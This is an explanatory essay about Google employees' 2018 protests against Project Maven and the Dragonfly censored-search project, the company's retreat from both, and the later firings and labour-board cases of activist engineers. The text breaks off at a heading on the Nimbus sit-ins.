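# Google's Project Maven and Dragonfly protests as precedents for dissent at AI labs

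## How did Google employees get the company to leave Project Maven?

In 2018 Google employees campaigned against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to apply machine learning to military drone footage. Later that year they campaigned against Dragonfly, a prototype search service for China that would have complied with state censorship. Google gave up both projects, and people inside and outside the AI industry have cited the campaigns ever since as proof that staff can change what an AI company does.

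The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Conger and Cameron made Google's role public in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. They described the initial goal as software that would automatically detect objects in drone video, in as many as 38 categories. It would also let the military track individuals as they came and went. By December 2017 the military was reportedly using the software against the Islamic State. The software marked objects in the video for a human analyst, whose conclusions could then feed into a decision to strike. It did not choose targets or fire weapons itself, and much of the later quarrel at Google was about what to call a tool used in this way.

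Google won its part of the Project Maven work in September 2017 as a subcontractor. The contract ran through ECS Federal, a technology staffing company in Northern Virginia, which hid Google's role from the public, according to The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018). After the news broke, Google said it was providing open-source tools from TensorFlow, its machine-learning library, for use on unclassified data and for "non-offensive uses only". An internal timeline obtained for The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) suggests closer involvement. A Google Cloud team visited an Air Force base in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would use the software, and Google's engineers kept refining the product with the military, including its user interface.

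Google was probably one of the easiest large companies to organise in. *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019) describes a weekly all-hands meeting, TGIF, where anyone could question the founders, and tens of thousands of internal mailing lists and message boards on subjects from engineering to cats. Google's engineers had no union and so no formal way to bargain, but they could reach one another quickly and had long been used to telling executives in public that they were wrong.

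An employee who objects to what an employer does can argue for change from inside or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman named these options voice and exit in 1970. Managers can ignore either one, and whether they do depends on leverage, meaning how much employees can harm the company if it ignores them.

### The campaign

Early in 2018, a group of influential software engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. National security agencies want that separation for their secret data, and without it Google would struggle to win sensitive military contracts for which Amazon and Microsoft were already equipped. This account comes from Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), which cites four current and former employees.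 One said that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, had agreed to postpone the feature, and another said that the engineers had managed to reduce its scope. The engineers became heroes to like-minded colleagues, who knew them as the "Group of Nine".

Most staff outside the cloud unit knew nothing of Maven until February, five months after Google signed the contract. Then an employee wrote an unsanctioned post about it on the company's internal social network, and debate spread across the mailing lists. On 6 March the technology site Gizmodo published Conger and Cameron's article.

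Executives responded with more discussion. Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, defended the project to staff, and the company held three town halls on the ethics of AI. At a TGIF meeting in March, an employee said she had left the Department of Defense to avoid contributing to military technology, and asked how she could let management know that this was not okay. Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, replied that being able to ask such a question there was itself a powerful voice. The organisers evidently wanted more than that. According to Kowitt, they made sure a question about Maven came up at TGIF every week, handed out stickers, filled the company's internal meme site with mockery and counted the people who quit.

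They also wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* reproduced the letter in full after it leaked to the New York Times in early April. It opens with "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." It closes by demanding that Google cancel the project immediately and "draft, publicize and enforce a clear policy" that neither the company nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". The signers also answered Greene's assurance that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. They said this ruled out a narrow set of direct uses, but the military could easily use the technology for such tasks once it had it. They dismissed the point that Microsoft and Amazon were doing similar work. They appealed to the company's interests as well as its conscience, warning that Maven would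 "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent".

The employees also had support from outside Google. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics, hosted an open letter, *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, which asked Google to end the contract, keep its users' personal data out of military operations and back a ban on autonomous weapons. More than 700 scholars had signed by the start of June and 1,179 by June 25. The signatories included Terry Winograd, who had supervised Google co-founder Larry Page's graduate work at Stanford.

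In May, enough employees began quitting over the contract to make the news. Gizmodo spoke to several of them and learned of an internal document in which many had explained why they left. Some objected to using algorithms for potentially lethal work that they thought humans should do. Others felt that executives no longer listened and had lost faith in them. At that point the pressure seemed to have achieved little, and Google was still defending Maven.

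Google gave way on Friday 1 June, when Greene told a meeting of the cloud division that the company would not renew the contract. Work would continue until March 2019, as The Intercept reported, and Google made no promise to stay out of other military AI contracts. But Bloomberg News' *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018) cites a jubilant email, seen by its reporters, that the organisers sent to the petition's signers that afternoon. They wrote that Greene had also ruled out "similar" contracts with the Defense Department, though nobody had yet defined "similar".

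Published counts of the petition's signatures rose over time because it stayed open. The Washington Times (2018) gave more than 3,100 for 4 April, Gizmodo nearly 4,000 in May, Bloomberg News over 4,000 in June, and Kowitt a final figure of nearly 5,000. Four thousand was roughly 5% of Google's full-time staff. Counts of the resignations are harder to reconcile. Gizmodo and The Intercept both reported about a dozen, the Bend Bulletin's *Google will not renew Pentagon contract for AI* (2018) only "a handful", and Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, "dozens". About a dozen is the best-founded number, since Gizmodo's reporters had talked to people who were leaving and to others who had seen the collected accounts. It covers the group that left that spring, and a few more may have followed.

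### Nine million dollars, or two hundred and fifty

Greene had defended the contract to staff partly by saying it was worth "only" $9 million, a tiny amount for a company with revenue of $110 billion the year before.

On 31 May, the day before Google announced its retreat, The Intercept published internal emails from the previous September that gave different figures for the deal. Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, had put the total at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. She expected budgeted spending to reach $250 million a year as the programme grew. That figure could be the Pentagon's budget for the entire programme, of which Google might have received a part, though the press generally took it as the revenue Google hoped for. Black also called Maven "directly related" to a plan for moving the Defense Department to the cloud, apparently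 the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, a contract worth $10 billion over ten years. The Pentagon was also speeding up Google's security certification because of Maven, which she thought "priceless".

The employees had been arguing about a small pilot, while the sales team saw it as a way into a large business. This difference mattered because a person might tolerate one modest contract but refuse to work for a defence contractor. It also mattered for employees' trust in management. On 8 June Greene conceded in an internal note that on Maven she "did not always have accurate information" and that the $9 million figure was wrong. She said she had not corrected it sooner because the correction would have leaked and set off another round of bad press.

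### Why Google gave way

Google never published a full account of its reasons, so any explanation has to work from fragments of unequal quality.

Fear of bad publicity is the best-supported explanation for Google's decision. In the September emails, months before any employee had protested, Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist at Google Cloud, warned colleagues that the contract was "red meat to the media". Greene's note of 8 June shows that she was still weighing what to tell her staff against how newspapers would use it. Her explanation on 1 June also fits, but it reached the public second-hand. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) quotes a Gizmodo report in which three anonymous sources said she called the backlash terrible for the company and said Google would not take Maven on again. Insiders created much of that publicity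 by leaking the project, the letter and then the figures.

It is less certain how much the petition itself mattered. Its text and approximate size are not disputed, but 95% of the staff had not signed it. The organisers told the signers, "We demonstrated that employees have a voice." Pichai played this down later in the year, saying, "We don't run the company by referendum," and that he had listened to the people who actually build AI. That still leaves room for employee influence, since many of Google's top AI researchers were worried about Maven, and Jeff Dean, its head of AI, had voiced reservations about autonomous weapons. The number of objectors may have mattered less than how hard some of them would have been to replace.

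This is also the best argument that fear over recruitment was a cause, but the evidence for that fear is thin. The letter raised the threat to recruitment, and one departing employee told Gizmodo that they could no longer recommend Google to anyone in good faith. No executive expresses worry about recruitment in the published emails.

All accounts of the Group of Nine's refusal come from anonymous current and former employees, who described it as a catalyst for the wider protest. The air gap they refused to build was not part of Maven, and Bloomberg News noted that Google could easily have found other engineers to build it. If the refusal hurt Google, it did so by delaying the bigger military contracts that Maven was supposed to lead to, and by setting an example. The resignations also did little direct harm, since Google lost only a dozen of its roughly 80,000 employees, but they kept the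 story in the news while management seemed to be waiting for the protest to pass.

Employees did not need much leverage, because leaving Maven cost Google little. By letting the contract expire, Google broke no agreement and gave up $15 million at most in current business. It was already unlikely to win the larger JEDI contract before the protest, because it had less experience than its rivals with the systems that big government agencies prefer. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018) wrote in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* that the company was hoping to head off a rebellion. Given the small loss, letting the contract expire was probably a sensible way to do so.

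### The case against the protesters

Critics thought the employees were wrong about the technology. Google's spokesperson had said that it was "intended to save lives", presumably because an analyst who sees more of what is in the picture should be less likely to mistake a civilian for a fighter. Chris Lynch, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, told the Center for Public Integrity that the military would use AI whatever Google did. If the best engineers stayed away, he said, the military would pay less capable people to build a worse product, "and there may be mistakes because of it".

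Critics also complained that defence policy in a democracy should be set by elected governments, which voters can remove, rather than by Google's unelected engineers, many of whom were not American. General Joe Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in November 2018 that he had a hard time with companies that pursued the Chinese market and then did not want to work for the US military. Michael Brown, director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, was still annoyed three years later. Fortune (2021) reported him saying that a vocal group, outnumbered by Google's own veterans and their families, had started to "dictate an agenda of activism".

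The academics replied that accuracy was the wrong measure. The United States carried out some strikes on people it could not name, because their movements as seen from the air fitted a pattern, and better object recognition would not make that lawful or just. They expected it to make one problem worse, because the more commanders trusted the software, the more tempted they would be to reduce human review. On authority, they answered that Google had gone into military work without any public debate. Voters can indeed hardly judge a contract that runs through an intermediary and that neither party announces.

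The word "veto" also overstates what the employees could do. After Google withdrew, more than a dozen large defence firms offered to take over the work. When people decline to build something, or a company declines to sell it, the government is still free to buy elsewhere. The objection is stronger against the letter's second demand, a permanent ban on "warfare technology". About one employee in twenty asked for this ban, which would have bound colleagues who were glad to help the military. But that is a problem of how Google should govern itself and does not put American democracy at risk.

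### What happened to the win

Six days after Greene's announcement, Google published its AI Principles, in which it said it would not design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or to "directly facilitate" injury. It also ruled out technologies that gather or use information for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". These limits were much narrower than the ban on warfare technology that the signers had asked for. Google could have argued that Maven, which flagged images for human review, complied with both. Google also said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

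In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for JEDI. In a statement included in The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon's $10 billion cloud-computing race*, Google said that it could not be sure the work would align with its AI principles and that parts of the contract required certifications it lacked. It also said that it would have bid for portions of the work had the Pentagon allowed several suppliers. JEDI is weak evidence of what the principles could do on their own, because Google could not have fulfilled the whole contract anyway and so lost little by declining it on principle.

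Google's commitments had loopholes from early on. In March 2019, as the Maven contract ended, The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, a senior vice president, told staff that an unnamed company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. That July, employees complained to The Intercept (2019) that Gradient Ventures, a Google investment fund, was backing start-ups that did the kind of work Google had promised to vet, including analyzing battlefield drone data for the Army. By November 2021, Google was pursuing JEDI's successor, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability.

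Google's formal commitment lasted six years and eight months. On 4 February 2025 the company removed its entire list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Pichai had attended Donald Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier. Google's explanation, in *Responsible AI*, was that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that democracies should lead its development amid global competition. It replaced the fixed exclusions with promises to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether the benefits of particular work "substantially outweigh potential risks". A spokesperson declined to answer Tiku and De Vynck's specific questions about weapons and surveillance for *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or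 surveillance* (2025). *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose".

Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data-analysis company that had long worked for the government, developed it into the Maven Smart System, which does much more than label video. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the system combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, and can propose which unit should strike a target and with what munitions. Since late 2024 it has also used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic.

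The United States relied on this system when it and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within about a month, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike on the first day hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. How far the software was to blame remains in dispute. Some press reports, citing US officials, mention over-reliance on AI alongside outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Officials told the New York Times in March that human error was the likelier cause, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI can speed up errors that come from unchallenged assumptions. He thinks AI could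 be built to help prevent these errors, but that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not get them.

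## What ended Dragonfly, and how much of it was the employees' doing?

Two months after Google agreed to leave Project Maven, most of its employees learned from the press that the company was building a censored search engine for China. The campaign against that project, Dragonfly, is harder to assess than the one against Maven. Google took almost a year to state plainly that it had stopped the project, and it never gave the protest as the reason. By then members of Congress, the vice president and human rights groups had also attacked Dragonfly, and a trade war had put Chinese approval in doubt.

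### What Google was building

Google ran a censored search service in China from 2006 to 2010. Google (2010) said it stopped because a cyber attack from China had hit the company, outsiders had been reading the Gmail accounts of dozens of human rights activists, and the state was blocking more and more of the web. Chinese officials would not negotiate over self-censorship, so Google redirected mainland users to an uncensored site in Hong Kong. By 2018 the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, kept most people in mainland China from using Google search.

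Sundar Pichai, chief executive since 2015, wanted Google to return to China, which by then had more than 750 million internet users. Engineers started work on Dragonfly in early 2017. The Intercept, drawing on internal documents, described an Android app that would remove websites blocked by the Great Firewall, such as Wikipedia and the BBC, from the first page of results and display a notice that some results might be missing for legal reasons. The app would show no results for search terms on Google's blacklist, which included the Mandarin for "human rights", "student protest" and "Nobel Prize".

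The app could also have exposed its users to the police. The Intercept's *Google China Prototype Links Searches to Phone Numbers* cited people familiar with the project who said that prototypes tied searches to the user's phone number. Jack Poulson, then a research scientist at Google, later wrote in The Intercept that employees had found the same link in the company's source code. Google planned to run the service with a partner in mainland China, where security agencies could obtain the records. The partner's staff could reportedly also have added terms to the blacklist, so Google might not have controlled what its search engine hid.

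### How Google kept the project secret

Managers had told only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees about Dragonfly. The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018) draws on accounts from four people who worked on it, three of them anonymous. Managers warned some of the team that they could lose their jobs if they discussed it with other colleagues. Executives often talked about it only in person and took no notes at senior meetings. Google's engineers share most of their code, so some employees' work went into Dragonfly without them knowing it existed.

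Google's legal, privacy and security teams normally review every product before launch. Yonatan Zunger, an engineer with 14 years at the company and the only named source, took on Dragonfly's privacy review in January 2017. He said Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's business in China, wanted the review to be a formality. Beaumont told the reviewers, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions," when he heard what they planned to check.

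They asked anyway. Their report concluded that the Chinese state would expect Google to serve as part of its policing and surveillance system, and that refusing would be difficult or impossible. Zunger meant to present this to Pichai and other leaders. When they finally met in late June 2017, he was already leaving for another job, and nobody told him or the security team about the meeting.

### The campaign

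The Intercept disclosed Dragonfly on 1 August 2018, relying partly on a source who had moral objections to the project. Employees began searching Google's code for traces of it and sharing what they found, while managers closed off documents about it. Executives did not address the whole staff for two weeks and were no more forthcoming with the press. Gallagher (2018), the reporter who broke the story, wrote in *Google China Censored Search Coverage* that he had found the spy agencies NSA and GCHQ more responsive than Google.

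By mid-August about 1,400 employees had signed a letter that some of the Maven organisers had helped to write. The text in BuzzFeed News' *Google Employees Are Organizing To Protest The Company's Secret, Censored Search Engine* does not demand that Google shelve Dragonfly, although Gizmodo later wrote that the employees wanted this. The letter's signers called for a "Code Yellow", Google's standard procedure for an urgent engineering problem, which puts an executive in charge and requires at least weekly updates. They also wanted an ethics review system that included rank-and-file staff, ombudspeople whom employees had helped to choose, enough openness for each person to decide what to work on, and published ethical assessments of Dragonfly, Maven and the air gap. Two employees justified these demands in a covering email, writing that fighting one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics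 whack-a-mole" and only worked if employees found out about the project.

When a company-wide meeting in August produced no real answer, Poulson gave notice and sent colleagues a six-page list of his objections. Some of them urged him to wait, since Google might still decide against launching. He told The Intercept that if he waited for the decision he would have no chance of changing it, whereas leaving first might have some effect. His notice led to a meeting with Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, who argued that the app would censor only a small number of queries and compared Chinese surveillance to secret American warrants. Poulson left on 31 August. He believed that about five people had resigned over Dragonfly and was surprised that there were so few. His departure probably mattered more outside the company. He went public in September and sent his objections to a Senate committee before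 it questioned Google's chief privacy officer on the 26th.

Google said publicly that Dragonfly was only an exploration. The Intercept's *Leaked Transcript of Private Meeting Contradicts Google’s Official Story on China* (9 October 2018) showed that Ben Gomes, the head of search, had told the team on 18 July that he hoped to launch in six to nine months. About 300 people had worked on the project, most of them full-time.

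The organisers had kept their protest inside the company because they thought private negotiation would work better. Executives would not engage, and 11 employees published a letter under their own names on 27 November demanding that Google cancel Dragonfly. Amnesty International protested outside Google offices in eight cities the same day. The letter had 407 names by noon on 28 November, according to Gizmodo's *Google Employees Demand Company Kill Censored Chinese Search Product*, and 445 by late that afternoon, according to The Intercept's *Hundreds of Google Employees Tell Bosses to Cancel Censored Search* (2018). That was under a third of the August total, but signing in public was much riskier.

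Other employees wanted the project to go ahead. 9to5Google's *Some Googlers support Dragonfly in opposing letter calling to continue project* relayed a report that 500 had signed an internal letter in its favour. The signers argued that Google could hardly claim to make information universally accessible while it was absent from the country with the most internet users. They accepted that a careless launch could do more harm than good, but thought continuing was the only way to find out. An engineer born in Beijing, who had worked for Google in China in 2006, had already called such hopes naive. He asked colleagues what the Chinese side stood to gain by letting Google back in, and doubted that the answer had anything to do with helping users.

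### The complaint that cut off the data

Dragonfly's worst technical setback came from a complaint by Google's own privacy staff. To decide which results to remove, the engineers needed to know what people in China search for. They could find out from 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google had bought in 2008 and that the Great Firewall does not block. The site sends its visitors' searches to Baidu, China's main search engine, but Google appears to have stored them first.

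Engineers took large samples of these queries and looked at the websites Google would return. They used a tool called BeaconTower to check which of those websites the Great Firewall blocked. This gave them a list of thousands of banned sites to build into the app.

Google's privacy staff are supposed to review any such use of people's searches, but nobody had told them about this one. They found out from The Intercept's reporting in August and confronted the executives in charge, who eventually barred the engineers from using the data. The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* quotes a source who called the data "integral to Dragonfly". The team had to switch to Chinese-language queries from countries such as the United States and Malaysia, where people search for different things, and this made it almost impossible to refine the results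 for users in China. Managers moved several groups of engineers to search projects for other countries, including India and Brazil.

This account rests on a few anonymous sources, and the lost data cannot be the whole explanation. Google already had a working prototype, and if executives had been determined to launch it, they could have put the 265.com data through a proper review and tried to get it back.

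### When did Google stop?

On 11 December Pichai told a House committee that Google had no plans to launch "right now", but would not rule out a future launch. Six days later The Intercept reported that work had effectively ended. In a confidential message that month, Caesar Sengupta, one of the project's leaders, also told team members that there were currently no plans to launch and that they would move to other budgets.

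Some employees did not believe it. The Intercept (2019) reported in March that they had been monitoring the code and had counted about 500 changes in December and more than 400 over January and February. About 100 people were still on Dragonfly's budget. This is weak evidence that Google was secretly continuing the project. The changes in January and February averaged about 200 a month, near the bottom of the monthly range of 150 to 500 since August 2017, and managers had told the team to finish its current tasks before moving. Fox Business' *Google continues work on controversial China search engine* reported that Google denied any work was under way.

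The clearest statement that Dragonfly had ended came on 16 July 2019, when Senator Josh Hawley asked Karan Bhatia, a Google vice president, whether the company had abandoned the project. "Yes, we have terminated that," Bhatia replied, according to the transcript in *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2019), from Hawley's office. He was probably describing an earlier decision more bluntly, since Google referred Gizmodo to its statement from March when asked about his answer. He also had good reason to be blunt, because President Trump had said hours earlier that he would look into accusations of treason against Google over China, as The Independent noted.

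Serious work on Dragonfly therefore most likely ended in the winter of 2018–19. Google has not gone back since. In August 2025, it denied rumours that it would restore its services on the mainland, according to Caixin Global's *Google Denies Rumors It Is Resuming Full Services on Chinese Mainland* (2025).

### Who ended it?

Six senators wrote to Pichai about Dragonfly on 3 August (Human Rights Watch, 2018), nearly two weeks before news of the employees' petition. Fourteen human rights groups also protested that month. Sixteen lawmakers wrote in September, and in early October Vice President Mike Pence called on Google to end the project immediately. The human rights groups wrote again in December, joined by others, in Citizen Lab's *Open Letter*, this time backing the employees. All of these critics were reacting to the leak, and most would probably have objected even if no employee had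 signed anything.

The best alternative explanation is that China was never going to let Google in. Managers had told Dragonfly's staff that the main obstacle was the trade war, which had slowed talks with officials in Beijing. Just after the leak, an unnamed official at China's internet regulator said a launch in 2018 was very unlikely, according to KrASIA's *Google to return to China*. But the signals were mixed. Detrick (2018), in *China's State Media Says Google Can Come Back*, described an article in the state-run *People's Daily* that welcomed Google back if it obeyed the law, though the newspaper then took the article down.

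Sengupta's December message supports this explanation. He reminded the team that managers had said in July, before the leak, that they did not feel they could make much progress for the moment, and wrote that many people had since left the project. But he was writing after months of bad publicity, when it suited Google to suggest that the project had faded by itself. Gomes had given a different impression in July. He knew that approval might not come soon, but he wanted the app ready to deploy quickly when it did. Engineers were still developing it in October on management's instructions. Uncertainty about Beijing explains why Google had not launched, but executives had been willing to keep building despite it, and the big change between July and December was that the project had become public.

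Employees were responsible for much of that change. Insiders supplied the leaks that set off the political reaction, and they also told the privacy team about the use of 265.com. Two sources told The Intercept that the leaks and the backlash inside and outside Google appeared to have forced executives to shelve the project, at least for a time. The effect of the employees' letters is much less certain. Work continued for at least two months after the first letter. The second came three weeks before the report that Dragonfly had effectively ended, but managers had begun moving engineers in the weeks before that report, possibly before anyone signed the letter. The second letter also came two weeks before Pichai had to appear before Congress. The timeline is consistent with the letters and the project's end sharing a cause, and with the leaks and the privacy complaint having done more than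 the letters.

### How Dragonfly differed from Maven

Maven was under a contract with an end date, so Google had to tell the Pentagon whether it would renew. Dragonfly had no users or launch date, so Google could stop work without announcing anything and keep the option of starting again. That made it easy for Google to give in, but employees could not tell whether they had won.

The Maven signers demanded cancellation from the start, but the first Dragonfly letter asked for information, because its organisers had concluded that they could not object to projects they had never heard of. Google did not satisfy that request. The November signers were still asking what they were building, and in March 2019 employees were counting code changes because managers would not discuss the project.

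Dragonfly also needed the approval of specialists. Unlike the engineers who refused to build the air gap, who had no formal right to block it, privacy staff had a recognised role in Google's procedures. Executives could not openly overrule them without admitting that they had broken company rules. In 2017, when hardly anyone knew of the project, Beaumont and other executives had been able to shut Zunger and his colleagues out of meetings. When the privacy team complained in 2018, the project was already in the newspapers, and Dragonfly's engineers lost the data they had been using.

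## What happened to the employees who organised?

Google is not known to have fired anyone for signing a letter against Maven or Dragonfly. About a dozen employees chose to resign over Maven, and a handful over Dragonfly. The retaliation claims and firings that people often associate with these protests came from later campaigns about sexual harassment, the US border agency and a cloud contract with Israel. Some of the same people took part in those campaigns, which helps explain the confusion.

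### Whittaker and Stapleton

Meredith Whittaker ran a research group at Google and had co-founded the AI Now Institute, a centre at New York University that studies the social effects of AI. She helped organise the campaign against Maven in 2018. That November she and Claire Stapleton, a marketing manager at YouTube, helped organise a walkout by about 20,000 employees over Google's handling of sexual harassment.

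In a letter to colleagues that Wired published on 22 April 2019, Stapleton and Whittaker both said Google then punished them. Stapleton wrote that two months after the walkout she learned she would lose half the people who reported to her, and that Google later told her to take medical leave although she was not ill. Google reversed the demotion, at least on paper, after she hired a lawyer. Whittaker wrote that she could stay at Google only if she gave up her work on AI ethics and at AI Now. Google denied retaliating against either of them and said it often reorganised teams and reassigned staff.

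Whittaker's claim is hard to tie to any one protest. By her account, the news came just after Google dissolved an outside council on AI ethics. Before that, she had supported a staff campaign against one of the council's members. Stapleton left Google by June 2019, and Whittaker left in July.

Neither claim led to a published ruling. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that hears complaints of illegal punishment at work, received a charge against Google in New York on the day Wired published the letter. The docket, *Google, LLC* (2019), shows that the agency approved the charge's withdrawal that December. It does not list who filed the charge, so the withdrawal cannot be treated as the outcome of either woman's claim.

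### Tighter rules

In 2019 Google cut back the openness that had made the 2018 campaigns possible. *Google Employees Fired Amid Activism Plan Federal Labor Complaint* (Bergen and Eidelson, 2019) reported that executives had ended the freewheeling weekly staff meetings, restricted which internal documents people could open and discouraged political discussion in the office.

Google also hired IRI Consultants, a firm known for anti-union work, and installed a new tool in employees' web browsers. Staff said the tool would report anyone who created a calendar event with more than 100 participants, which would catch most attempts to organise a protest. Google denied that either the tool or the consultancy was meant to curb activism, according to *Google Fires 4 Employees for Violating Data Security* (De Vynck, Bergen and Gallagher, 2019).

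Evidence from a later labour case makes the denial about the consultancy, IRI, hard to believe. Google had run a programme to discourage activism and convince workers that "unions suck", a phrase repeated in APH Networks' *Google Settles with 6 Engineers Over Workplace Activism*. Google replied that it had explored ideas with IRI but decided not to use them.

In September 2019, Google settled a case with the NLRB by agreeing to post a notice of employees' rights, including the right to discuss their working conditions. Accounts differ on whose complaint led to the settlement. The best match is the NLRB docket *Google, Inc., a subsidiary of Alphabet, Inc* (2017), which opens with a charge from June 2017 and has an order dated 10 September 2019. Press reports at the time linked the settlement to Kevin Cernekee, an engineer who said Google had punished him for conservative views. If this is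 the right docket, the complaint was older than Google's Maven contract and had nothing to do with the walkout.

### The firings of November 2019

Google put two software engineers, Rebecca Rivers and Laurence Berland, on leave in early November 2019. More than 200 people demonstrated outside its San Francisco office to demand their return. The following Monday, 25 November, Google fired Rivers, Berland and two other engineers, Paul Duke and Sophie Waldman.

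Rivers, Duke and Waldman had helped write a petition that summer asking Google not to work for Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the US border agency, or for related agencies. About 1,500 employees signed it, according to Engadget's *NLRB expands its Google complaint for alleged retaliatory dismissals*. Berland had been active in protests over how YouTube handled hate speech. All four told Bloomberg News that Google had fired them for organising against the CBP work and for other workplace advocacy.

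Google told all its staff in a memo, which De Vynck and colleagues reproduced in full, that the four had broken data-security rules. It said they had searched systematically for other people's work, distributed material outside the scope of their jobs and carried on after a warning. According to Google, one had subscribed to many colleagues' calendars and received emails about their movements, including medical appointments and family activities. It added that some of those colleagues said they felt unsafe, and that screenshots of their calendars ended up outside the company.

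The engineers disputed this, though Berland agreed that he had followed certain calendars, which Google had left open to staff. Eidelson (2021) reported in *Google settles with employee who said he was fired over activism* that Berland later testified he wanted to know what part an anti-union consultancy was playing in Google's censorship of internal criticism. Jeffrey Hirsch, a law professor and former NLRB attorney, told De Vynck and colleagues that the case would depend on whether Google had fired other people for the same conduct. If it had not, it would probably have to rehire the engineers. The privacy complaint was still serious, since colleagues had good reason to object to someone tracking their medical appointments, whatever his purpose.

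In December Google fired a fifth engineer, Kathryn Spiers, who had written a browser pop-up that told colleagues about their labour rights. Google again said the reason was a breach of its security rules.

### What US labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 prohibits employers from punishing employees for protected concerted activity. Employees do not need a union to be protected, but they must act together, or one must act on behalf of others, and the purpose must be their "mutual aid or protection" as employees. Two colleagues who complain about low pay or a dangerous machine clearly qualify, because they want better treatment at work. Supervisors do not have this protection.

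A protest about what a product does to other people fits the legal definition of protected activity less clearly. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) the Supreme Court protected workers who handed out a newsletter on political matters such as the minimum wage, but it also said that the law would not cover causes too weakly linked to the workers' own interests. In 1953 the Court had upheld the firing of television technicians who, during a contract dispute, gave out leaflets attacking the station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. An engineer who says only that Google should not help the border agency may be unprotected for the same reason.

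Employees can strengthen their case by asking for something that concerns their own work, such as the right to know what they are building or to refuse to build it. By that standard, the signers of the first Dragonfly letter, who asked for enough openness to choose their projects, had a stronger case than the signers of the Maven letter, who told Google what business to be in, though no court or labour board has tested either case.

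### How the NLRB case ended

The fired engineers' case began at the NLRB in December 2019. A year later the agency issued a complaint that covered only Berland and Spiers. It accused Google of spying on workers and illegally firing the two, and sought their reinstatement, Abril (2020) reported in *Google illegally fired two activist employees, federal labor board alleges*. The agency also alleged that Google, to discourage organising, had banned looking at colleagues' calendars without a business purpose, according to passages of the complaint quoted by WSWS (2020), a socialist news site. Google said it was confident in its decision and its legal position.

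The NLRB at first dismissed the claims of Rivers, Duke and Waldman. Their attorney, Laurie Burgess, said the agency's lawyers had concluded that the law didn't protect protest against the CBP work. In 2021, after the White House changed hands, the NLRB's new acting general counsel, Peter Sung Ohr, wrote that Google had "arguably violated" the law by firing the three, BloombergQuint reported. The agency added them to the complaint that June. The facts of the firings had not changed, so legal protection for employees who protest about a product may depend heavily on who runs the agency.

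Berland left the case first, through a private settlement with Google that the NLRB approved in July 2021 on undisclosed terms. Michael Duff, a former labour board attorney, told Eidelson that workers in such settlements usually receive back pay but don't return to the job. The trial on the other claims opened in August. The judge ordered Kent Walker, by then Google's chief legal officer, to answer questions about a blog post that accused the workers of misconduct. The post had appeared under Walker's name, but he said in a sworn statement that other people had written it and he had only approved it. The judge also ordered Google to produce more than 1,500 documents it had tried to withhold as privileged, according to Masmoudi (2022).

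In November 2021, three of the workers also sued Google for breach of contract. They argued that its code of conduct, which included the phrase "Don't be evil", was part of their contract, and that Google broke that contract by firing them for opposing the CBP work.

Google settled both cases in March 2022, again on undisclosed terms, according to Style Magazine's *Google settles with 6 engineers who alleged they faced retaliation for organizing*. Masmoudi counts four former engineers in the settlement, not six. The counts may differ partly because one of the people who had filed complaints still worked at Google. The company said it was pleased to avoid years of litigation and stood by its security policies.

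Because the case settled, no judge decided whether Google had fired the engineers for organising, or whether the law protected a protest against the CBP contract. Spiers called the result about as much of a victory as anyone could get through the NLRB, though she had spent two years seeking reinstatement. In her view, Google could fire anyone it liked as long as it was prepared to fight the case. That overstates the law, because the agency can order an employer to reinstate workers with back pay. But it cannot impose punitive damages, and appeals can last for years, so a company as rich as Google has little to fear from losing.

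### The Nimbus sit-ins

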